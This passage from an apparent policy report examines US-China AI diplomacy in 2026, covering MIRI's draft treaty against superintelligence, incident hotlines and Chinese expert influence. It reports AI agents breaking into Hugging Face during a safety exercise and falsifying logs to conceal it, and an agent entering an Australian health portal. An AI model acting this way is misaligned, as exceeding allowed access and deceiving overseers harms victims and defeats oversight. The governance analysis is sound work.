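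The signatories disagree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes some of their comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not be excessive. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to start designing them before the government gets involved.

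OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, and Meta declined to comment. In September, lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. They wanted the laboratories to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing.

The employees' letter is good evidence that many people who build frontier AI want the kind of assurance needed in the payoff example. It is much weaker evidence that states could agree, because the signatories addressed only the US government, and the Chinese government would have to want the same tools and trust them.

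### The draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, drafted an example of a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its fifteen articles borrow heavily from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The researchers expect governments to spread its contents over several agreements.

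The draft is open to every country, but it starts with the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In Articles I and II of the draft, each party promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from building it. Each also promises to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the parties also ban the steps that lead to superintelligence. They presume that anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission is trying to build it.

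Under Articles IV to VII, the parties ban the largest training runs. Medium-sized runs need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, and developers may use only techniques on an approved list. Owners must keep all but small groups of AI chips in declared facilities, where inspectors check their use. The parties also track newly made chips.

Under Articles VIII and IX, the parties restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Some of this research is prohibited, and the parties may not fund, teach or publish it. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a job that takes 1,000 chips today would take about four chips five years from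 now, and inspectors could no longer find the people doing it.

Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview them. As a precedent for helping researchers who lose their jobs, Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

Under the treaty, people could continue to use existing chatbots, and companies could keep their chips and rent them out. Small training runs would need no permission. Research into specific uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling could continue, and the treaty's technical body could exempt larger projects in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. The main change most people would notice is that general-purpose AI had stopped improving.

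**The governing body (Article III).** An Executive Council makes the main decisions, and the United States and China are its first members. It acts only by consensus and appoints a Director-General to run a Coalition Technical Body for a four-year term, renewable once. In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, chips or research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. For Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, the draft suggests a separate arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections.

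The consensus rule protects both China and the United States, but it also lets either country block a special inspection of its own sites or a finding that it had cheated. The council could do very little in a serious dispute between them, so each country keeps its own intelligence effort and receives everything the Technical Body learns.

**Disputes and revision (Articles X to XIV).** The parties share information and protect whistle-blowers. A government accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. As a last resort, states may use sabotage or military force to stop a dangerous project. The Technical Body tests new models to see whether the limits still work. The council can amend the treaty by consensus, while other parties can only recommend changes. All parties meet every three years to review the treaty.

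Under Article XV, the treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, the other parties may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

These terms might work for a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China give up its chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. A government that accepted such a switch would have to trust its rival not to use it in an unrelated crisis.

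The halt would last until the dangers had passed. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a years-long record of successful alignment research, expert consensus on which methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

### A path in six stages

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all this at once. They describe one possible path, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

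1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, rule out certain uses of AI, and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and announce major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check them.
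4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on alignment, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and allow superintelligence under continued safeguards.

The incident channel that Xi and Trump agreed to set up would fit in the second stage. In the first two stages, each government can still build whatever it likes. The difficult step is moving from telling each other about training runs to cancelling them. A successful hotline would show that the two governments can communicate, but it would be weak evidence that either would accept a cap.

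### Would leaders sign?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to halt AI development, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since governments demand strict precautions against far smaller risks from nuclear power. Leaders might also want a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or AI-assisted terrorism.

The reply depends on a change of mind that has not happened in Washington or Beijing. The incentive to race also depends on the value of leading. If leading alone were worth 100 in the payoff example instead of 10, racing would remain the best response to the other side's restraint until the risk passed 47 per cent. A leader who thinks AI will decide who rules the world could accept every warning from Chinese and American scientists and still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about the value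 of leading may therefore help the case for a treaty as much as another warning would.

Beijing might also fear that a treaty would preserve the American lead. American companies could keep using the stronger models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could no longer train models to match them. Scher and colleagues don't answer this objection directly, but some of their terms would help China. China would get an equal seat and a veto, and the treaty would normally allow parties to sell AI chips to each other, which would reverse much of current American policy. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the treaty's drawbacks.

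Other countries have more to complain about, because they could not vote on amendments and would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy equipment for making AI chips. The draft lets the council admit more members only if both governments agree. India or France might reasonably see the treaty as a way for two powers to share control of AI.

### Would it hold, and who would hold the power?

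A country could stay out of the treaty or cheat on it. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to chips, and by imposing sanctions if necessary. Parties would refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that strong enforcement would make racing less attractive. In the payoff example, if penalties cut the value of leading alone from 10 to 5, even a leader who saw no danger would do best to hold back as long as the other side did.

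Penalties work better against a small country than against either founder, since penalties on one founder would have to come mainly from the other. Scher and colleagues admit they cannot predict how well their measures would work. A state that openly broke the agreement might also move quickly, because the chips would still exist. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using AI, and accepted a shorter warning time.

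Enforcement could also give governments dangerous powers, since officials would watch data centres and track researchers, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because the first superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give between one and ten people control of the world. They propose narrow legal powers, openness and supervision by several countries as safeguards.

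Their comparison is fair if someone would otherwise build an obedient superintelligence. But they think developers are not on track to do that, so on their view the main reason to accept the new powers is the risk of extinction. The safeguards would also depend on domestic courts and politics. Under the draft, governments would protect whistle-blowers and offer them asylum, but a Chinese engineer who reported a secret data centre would have to get out of China to receive asylum.

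## The view that narrow talks are the most that can be had, and what they have produced

Few people who follow the official US-China talks expect anything like MIRI's draft treaty. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said afterwards that these limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported his view and those of four other US-based analysts.

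McGuire argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence between them.

The others' goals are about as limited. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could support later ones. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, have thought mostly about what an incident channel would need.

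Chinese analysts make a similar case. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wrote shortly before the September summit that dialogue cannot end the rivalry but can stop it from causing a crisis (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*). Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Writing for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, Li suggests that the two countries start by notifying each other of major AI incidents and working through extreme scenarios together, because no single country could bear the harm of learning from a serious accident.

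Liu Chong, also of CICIR, proposes that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response instead of fixed red lines. A red line like those the scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024 requires both governments to decide in advance which ability to forbid, and to admit it later if one of their own companies crosses it. Response levels would require less of the two governments, which might agree, for example, that a break-in at one company requires a technical notice within days and an attack on a power grid requires a phone call from a minister within the hour.

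They could revise the levels as the technology changed, and nobody would have to cancel a project. But the levels would also never require a developer to stop. The highest level would apply only once something had gone badly wrong, which is too late for anyone who thinks it might be impossible to recover from the first serious loss of control.

In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu (2024), who came to AI from arms control, describes unofficial talks he attended and argues that China and the United States should still be able to build what Moscow and Washington built in the Cold War. Scholars have already done some of the work on shared terms. According to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, CISS and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, and each side has published three reports on AI terminology.

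The Carnegie Endowment would start with tests for extreme risks, which it compares to crash tests for cars. The comparison is imperfect because developers update AI models after release and users discover new abilities in them. The two countries could still compare how they organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave.

### Two years and one meeting

In November 2023, two weeks after the non-binding Bletchley Declaration, Xi met President Biden in Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about an emergency line for AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

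The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four attendees said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but soon lost them, because the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic concern. The two governments discussed risks and global governance but announced no agreement. Tsinghua CISS later wrote that the meeting had made AI a standing item in talks between the governments. Yet two years later, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still counted the Geneva meeting as the only official round.

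Xi and Biden went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when they said that humans should control nuclear weapons and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments have stood by the nuclear part, but they probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide on a launch. The statement didn't cover AI systems that might advise the person deciding, and it gave neither side a way to check on the other. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, has since written that counting algorithms is much harder than counting missiles.

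Little followed. Trump took office in January 2025, and the official dialogue did not resume that year.

### Beijing and Washington in 2026

The two governments returned to the subject after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company withheld it from public release. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the countries would set up a "protocol" for AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). That aim suited both sides because neither had to accept that its own government or companies were the danger.

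China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the Chinese and US leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. The ministry gave no date or agenda. AI seems to have been less prominent in the White House's account of the visit. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* describes that account in some detail, including beef and poultry, but doesn't mention AI.

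The governments then took four months to meet. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By then, negotiators had discussed how to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

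The White House announced two results on AI from the Washington summit: a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China also listed the dialogue and the channel in its own eight-point account. The two governments also promised faster work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

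The two governments did not agree on what to call the technology. The White House said both countries would call it "super intelligence". China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and that everyone could keep discussing the question as the technology developed, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement matters because an incident channel needs both sides to use words in the same way.

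Neither side agreed to slow down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Lee reports that Xi said during the visit that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. The governments did not publish a definition of an incident or say who would answer a call.

It is unclear how far the governments got in setting up the channel. In early October Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood it was already running. But in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent described it as something the governments were still setting up. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

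Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This would extend the talks from warnings about accidents to methods that could prevent them, but it was only an expectation. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

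### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips. Almost everything known about what they agreed on AI comes from the American side. Trump said the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from a news aggregator, used the phrase "minimum guardrails" and added that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without defining it. A company or an army could not work out from either phrase what it had to do differently.

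Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements and said that competition between the two countries would not affect it.

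China published its own record of the meeting the day before Trump and Bessent spoke. jacquesthibs describes that record as short and finds little further detail in it. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi spoke in his opening remarks about managing differences and keeping relations stable. Beijing may well accept Bessent's version, but a promise that one side describes on television is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both sides put on record.

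Bessent also worded the promise in two ways, first referring to "any military decisions" and then saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Even the broader version depends on what the human does. According to Chinese state television, CNN reported in September that US forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly said it was carrying nuclear material. An analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. The analyst's involvement did not prevent the mistake, but an officer took a second look and stopped the boarding.

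On 3 December it was still unclear whether the November round of the dialogue had taken place. The Korea Times had taken the September announcement to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, so the governments may count the leaders' hour of talks there as the exchange they promised. If they do, the specialists who would have to agree on definitions and thresholds may not have met since September. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expects them to deal with import duties and the tariff truce.

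### How an incident channel would work

Neither government has published a design for the channel. The analysts who spoke to VOA described parts of one, which fit together roughly as follows.

1. A company that has a serious incident tells its own government. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that oblige the big AI companies to do so.
2. Officials decide what kind of event it is, using a definition that both countries share. Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI.
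3. They compare the event with an agreed threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
4. A named official contacts a named counterpart. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing safety institutions or in new regulators. If the incident touches nuclear command systems or something equally critical, Sisson wants the message to reach both leaders quickly.
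5. The sender passes on enough for the other side to protect itself, and the receiver keeps it confidential. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows where each of these steps could fail. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into the site during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

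If the duty to report fell only on the developer, the US government would have heard nothing until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face could have reported it sooner, though perhaps without knowing who was responsible. A workable rule would therefore have to require victims as well as developers to report an attack, even if no one yet understands the cause.

The delay also makes the event hard to classify. On 16 July the break-in could have been the work of criminals or a foreign state, and by 20 July it looked like an accident. If the agents had broken into a Chinese site instead, officials in Beijing would have spent a week wondering whether Washington had ordered the attack. American officials could not have reassured them, because they did not know what had happened either. At best, they could have sent an early notice saying that they were investigating and had not ordered the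 attack.

Triolo's trigger would have justified a warning about the break-in as soon as the US government learned that an AI agent was behind it. Chan's probably would not have, since no hospital shut down. A high threshold would reserve the line for emergencies, but it would also have excluded the incident that helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports. Liu's response levels would help because a case like Hugging Face could go to technical staff, while a hospital attack went to ministers.

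The call also has to reach someone who can act on it. Bessent has done most of the public talking for the American side, but a Treasury secretary does not normally deal with hacked servers. China's diplomats do not police networks either, and CnAISDA, the obvious technical contact, had no staff in 2025. A warning that reached the wrong office could easily sit there for a day.

Secrecy is probably the hardest part. Chinese developers publish models on Hugging Face too, so Beijing would want to know how the agents got in and whether they had tampered with anything. A detailed answer could help an attacker and would reveal what OpenAI's unreleased systems could do. The US government could perhaps share the signs of an intrusion and the fix, but withhold how the agents had found the weakness.

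The Chinese side would still have to decide whether to believe a warning. A government that had ordered an attack could blame escaped agents, and falsified logs would make that story hard to disprove. Officials would be more likely to believe a warning about a serious incident if they had already received honest warnings about several small ones, which is another reason to start with a low threshold for issuing them.

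A channel between two governments also does not help other countries. In June an OpenAI agent got into the data portal of an Australian government health agency, took internal files and tried to write to the server, according to Chinese state television. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to a few days earlier would not have warned Australia.

### Do narrow talks lead to limits or replace them?

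People who hope for limits have a reason to support narrow talks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, wants the administration to raise pacing with Beijing and has proposed five goals, beginning with an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. It argues that nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious proposal. On 8 September Bessent had ruled out a pause, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A standing dialogue would at least give his officials a chance to find out whether that is true.

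Preparing for a channel would also help with a stricter agreement. A government cannot enforce a limit on AI if its companies don't have to report what happens in their laboratories, and two governments cannot agree on a limit if they mean different things by "dangerous system". To set up the channel, both countries would have to start on these problems, but neither would have to give up any capability.

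Supporters often point to the Cold War. Geoffrey Hinton told Chinese state television that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate against nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 almost led to war, the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct line. In August the line was working, and they signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the line led to the treaty, since the crisis gave the two governments a reason to want both. By comparison, China and the United States agreed in principle in May 2026 to talk about AI, and were still setting up their direct line in November.

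The opposite worry is that narrow talks let leaders appear to be dealing with the danger while their companies carry on as before. Trump could agree to a dialogue and leave AI "exactly where it is" because the dialogue placed no requirements on American laboratories. Narrow talks have also let the two governments repeat much the same announcement. They agreed to hold talks on AI in November 2023 and again in May 2026, and in September 2026 they announced a dialogue as though it were new.

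The narrow scope that makes the talks possible may also keep them from going further. Sun Chenghao of CISS said in May that discussing advanced chips in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, he says China is concerned that "security" could become a tool for holding back its technology. Leaving chips out probably does make it easier to talk about accidents. But a cap on training would limit how countries use chips, so they cannot agree on one in talks that never cover chips.

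For now, the worry that narrow talks will replace a stronger agreement seems overstated. That can happen only if a stronger agreement is available, and in 2026 both governments had refused to slow down before the dialogue began. The worry would become more serious if a bad accident made leaders willing to accept limits, but they decided that the hotline was enough.

There is little evidence, though, that the talks have changed anyone's mind. In Geneva the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI. In June 2026 Xi warned of a "loss of control", and a month later he called on countries to work together to keep AI under human control, as CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports. This large change came during two years in which the governments held no official talks on AI. In the Gulf News report, Brian Tse of Concordia AI gives other reasons for Beijing's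 growing concern: sudden jumps in what AI can do, the automation of AI development, and incidents that served as "warning shots". If he is right, events are more likely than meetings to make either government want limits. The talks would then be most useful for preparing definitions, contacts and reporting rules in advance, but by early December neither government had announced any.

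## Has expert advice changed what Beijing does?

Chinese officials consult AI experts, several of whom fear that people could lose control of AI. It is harder to tell whether this advice changes what officials do, since they might have done the same things anyway. In a convincing case of influence, experts would raise an idea before officials did, the idea would then appear in a government document, and someone would act differently afterward. For example, a regulator might refuse an application, a ministry might fund research, or a company might hold back a model. There should also be no better explanation for the change, such as a weak economy or an accident in the news.

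### The generative AI rules of 2023

The clearest case is the regulation on generative AI, which experts made looser. The CAC's April 2023 draft required a level of truth and accuracy that no developer could meet. Over the next three months, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly lobbied for similar changes. According to Singer and Sheehan, the final text reflected many of the experts' suggestions.

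Under that text, developers only had to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and the rules no longer applied to systems that companies or institutes did not offer to the public. Behaviour also changed after the rules took effect on 15 August, with Baidu opening Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August.

The government had other reasons to soften its draft rules. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023, ChatGPT had shown that Chinese companies were behind, and officials did not yet know how much harm the American chip controls would do. Officials would probably have softened the draft even if the experts had said nothing. But these pressures don't explain the particular edits, because officials who want growth still need someone to point out which words make a rule impossible to obey. The experts probably influenced how officials loosened the rules more than whether they did.

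Their advice also matched what the leadership already wanted. Zhang Linghan, a leading legal scholar of AI, took the title of one analysis from a Party saying: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." A scientist who asks for a burdensome new restriction can't count on the same reception.

### The Party resolution of July 2024

The Party leadership at least addressed restricting AI in July 2024, at a meeting that sets economic and social policy about once every five years. It resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", according to the official translation.

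Since *anquan* can mean safety or security, the clause could have been about censorship. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, infers its meaning from where it appears. The drafters put it in a subsection on public safety, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and covered content produced by generative AI in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had in mind large-scale dangers to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics.

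Official commentaries over the following weeks were less clear. An explainer published with the resolution mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* came closer to the scientists' concerns and called for research into "frontier safety technology".

Experts had raised the idea first. At a conference in Shanghai earlier that July, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that researchers urgently needed to shift their efforts towards safety. Zhou's laboratory and a group of policy advisers also published a report asking governments to fund safety research as a public good. But a drafting group led by Xi had been working on the resolution since late 2023, so the speeches probably came too late to explain the clause. Earlier advice could explain it, and so could the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where foreign governments had put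 extreme risks on the diplomatic agenda just before the drafting began.

Beijing's actions changed much less than its official language. Singer and Sheehan found that months passed without clear signs of a government-linked safety institution. In 2024 Sheehan had suggested watching for new or stronger institutions devoted to frontier safety, and for rules requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities. CnAISDA was a weak version of such an institution and had no staff of its own in 2025. Chinese and foreign scientists meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a year after the resolution, were still asking for mandatory safety evaluations.

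### Two lectures to the Politburo

Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning had the most direct access. Gao lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018, and Zheng in April 2025. The Party does not publish these lectures, but it publishes summaries of what Xi says at the sessions, so his remarks in 2018 and 2025 can be compared.

In 2018 Xi spoke mainly about leading the world in AI and using it in the economy. He also asked officials to guard against its risks and keep it "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks Chinese leaders who used this phrase in those years meant national security and China's control over the technology, rather than the safety of the systems themselves. In 2025 Xi said AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

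Xi repeated this request when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua's commentary on the speech. Ministries can safely spend money on an idea that Xi has repeated for more than a year, to foreign audiences as well as to the Politburo.

The lecturers may have had little influence. Gao published his paper on runaway self-improvement in 2021, three years after his lecture, and Zheng gave his public warning in Shanghai three months after his own lecture. So the leadership did not choose either man because of those warnings, although both may already have said similar things in private. Party offices also choose the topic and speaker and review the text beforehand, so a lecture is better evidence of what the leaders wanted to hear about than of what the scientist wanted them to know.

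The leaders' economic plans contrast with their speeches on safety. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* examines the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence in the current Five-Year Plan. In 2017 a reader could safely take the term to mean general-purpose AI, but the drafters of the new plan list it as a separate goal from general-purpose large models. So the leaders who heard two scientists lecture on AI also decided to pursue the kind of system that those scientists have warned about. They might reply that they want it built under supervision, including the monitoring that Xi asked for.

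### The safety frameworks

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published three editions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Loss of control became more prominent each time. In the first edition, the drafters treated it as a future danger they could not rule out. In the second, they made preventing it part of one of the framework's basic principles and proposed grading risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. In the third, they included it in the preface's warning about self-improving AI.

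No other series of official texts has moved so steadily towards the scientists' view. Expert advice could have reached the drafters through Zhou Bowen, who chairs the committee's working group on AI safety standards. The third edition may instead have been a response to events, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months before it appeared and drafters could have understood the danger from the news alone. But the attack can't explain the changes in 2025. Expert advice and the rapid progress of the models both seem likely to have contributed to those.

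The framework has no legal force, so developers don't have to follow it unless it is turned into a requirement. TC260 has done this before. After the generative AI rules came into force, it wrote a detailed standard listing what developers should check before filing a service with the CAC. If the committee added a test for self-replication or deception to that standard, companies would have to run it or risk having their filing refused. That would be much better evidence of influence than more strong language in a preface.

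The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already written tests of this kind. Their framework, published in July 2025, sets a yellow line for each danger as an early warning and a red line that no developer should cross. A model that has crossed neither is in the green zone. The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models and published the results.

| Danger | Where most models fell |
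|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green |
| Self-replication | Green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Strategic deception | Green, with some reasoning models in yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow could not be ruled out |

The idea came from abroad, since Western developers had published similar frameworks earlier. The government did not issue the document, and no company has to follow it. Some behaviour did change, because a laboratory that depends on state support used staff and computing power to run tests that Chinese evaluators had hardly run before. No Chinese company seems to have said publicly that it held back a model because of the results, but the laboratory found that no model had crossed a red line, so none needed to be held back. The first real test of the framework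 will come when a Chinese model crosses a red line while its developer is under pressure to release it on schedule.

### The AI law

Scholars have also drafted whole laws for the government. After the State Council put an AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law that included a national AI office and a list of activities that would need a permit. Zhang Linghan and colleagues published another draft in March 2024. The government then postponed the law and, according to Singer and Sheehan, kept adjusting its existing rules instead.

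In May 2026, Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on the law, which would build on the rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*).

By May, the scholars' drafts had been available for more than two years, so they do not explain the timing. More recently, Anthropic had built Mythos, companies were releasing agents, and officials had become more worried about jobs. The drafts may still affect the law's contents and may have made it easier to start quickly. Even so, a general AI law could deal mostly with labelling, copyright and liability, and give the dangers that worry Zheng and Gao only a sentence or two.

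### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, carried an official warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The text containing the warning imposes no duties on anyone. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such an explosion in 1965, and Gao's 2021 paper brought the same argument to China's scientific elite.

The Chinese phrase in the article, *zhineng baofa*, is a little ambiguous. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take it to mean an "intelligence burst", which could be any sudden spurt of progress. These readers would still see the warning about human survival, but might miss the idea that AI's own improvement drives the process.

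Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet rests mainly on the journal's readers, officials who study *Qiushi* to learn what the Party is thinking. An official who had wanted to raise the danger in a meeting but feared sounding like an American doomsayer can now cite the Party's own journal, which is a real change even if the leadership did not order the article.

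The other reading is that the article expresses the journal's view and does not announce a change of policy. Its author did not propose a slowdown, and Party publications carried quite different opinions in the same months. In the same issue, the writer Zhou Guoping argued that AI is a machine and not a new species, shows no clear sign of becoming conscious, and lacks the intuition needed for revolutionary discoveries. In June, Yang Jianlei had written in *Qiushi*'s sister journal *Hongqi Wengao* that panic about machines replacing humans was among the misunderstandings that could lead to strategic mistakes. In a *People's Daily* commentary in early November, Zhang Taofu reassured readers that the "singularity" had not arrived and that humans still held the initiative.

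Not all of these authors contradict the warning. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Zhong Yan explained on *Qiushi*'s website that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. Zhong used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is told to make paper clips and, without any malice, turns the whole planet into them. Zhong also reported a growing view that loss of control was a real risk, but concluded that people must never respond by refusing to develop AI, and should speed up governance while they develop it.

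Zhong's piece makes the November warning look less like a sudden change. The *People's Daily* had also published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi in January, so Party media had been covering the subject all year. The November warning described the danger in stronger terms but recommended the same response.

Officials with power over companies have other priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September about the dangers of AI. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* reports that he put threats to social stability, including deepfakes and influence operations, first and cyberthreats second. He did not mention human extinction. His list is probably a better guide to what the state will police next year than an article in a theory journal.

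Chinese companies do not seem to expect a crackdown on self-improving AI either. In the week of the article, jacquesthibs described company leaders talking about it openly. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the approach "a very plain idea". In 2024, Zhipu's chief executive signed the scientists' Beijing statement, which proposed a ban on systems that improve themselves without human involvement. Zhipu may intend to keep people in charge of the process, but it is still moving towards the kind of system he signed a warning about.

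The evidence so far suggests that policy has not shifted. If the CAC asked Zhipu how it planned to supervise a model that trains itself, and made the model's release depend on the answer, that would suggest a shift.

### The Hong Kong forum

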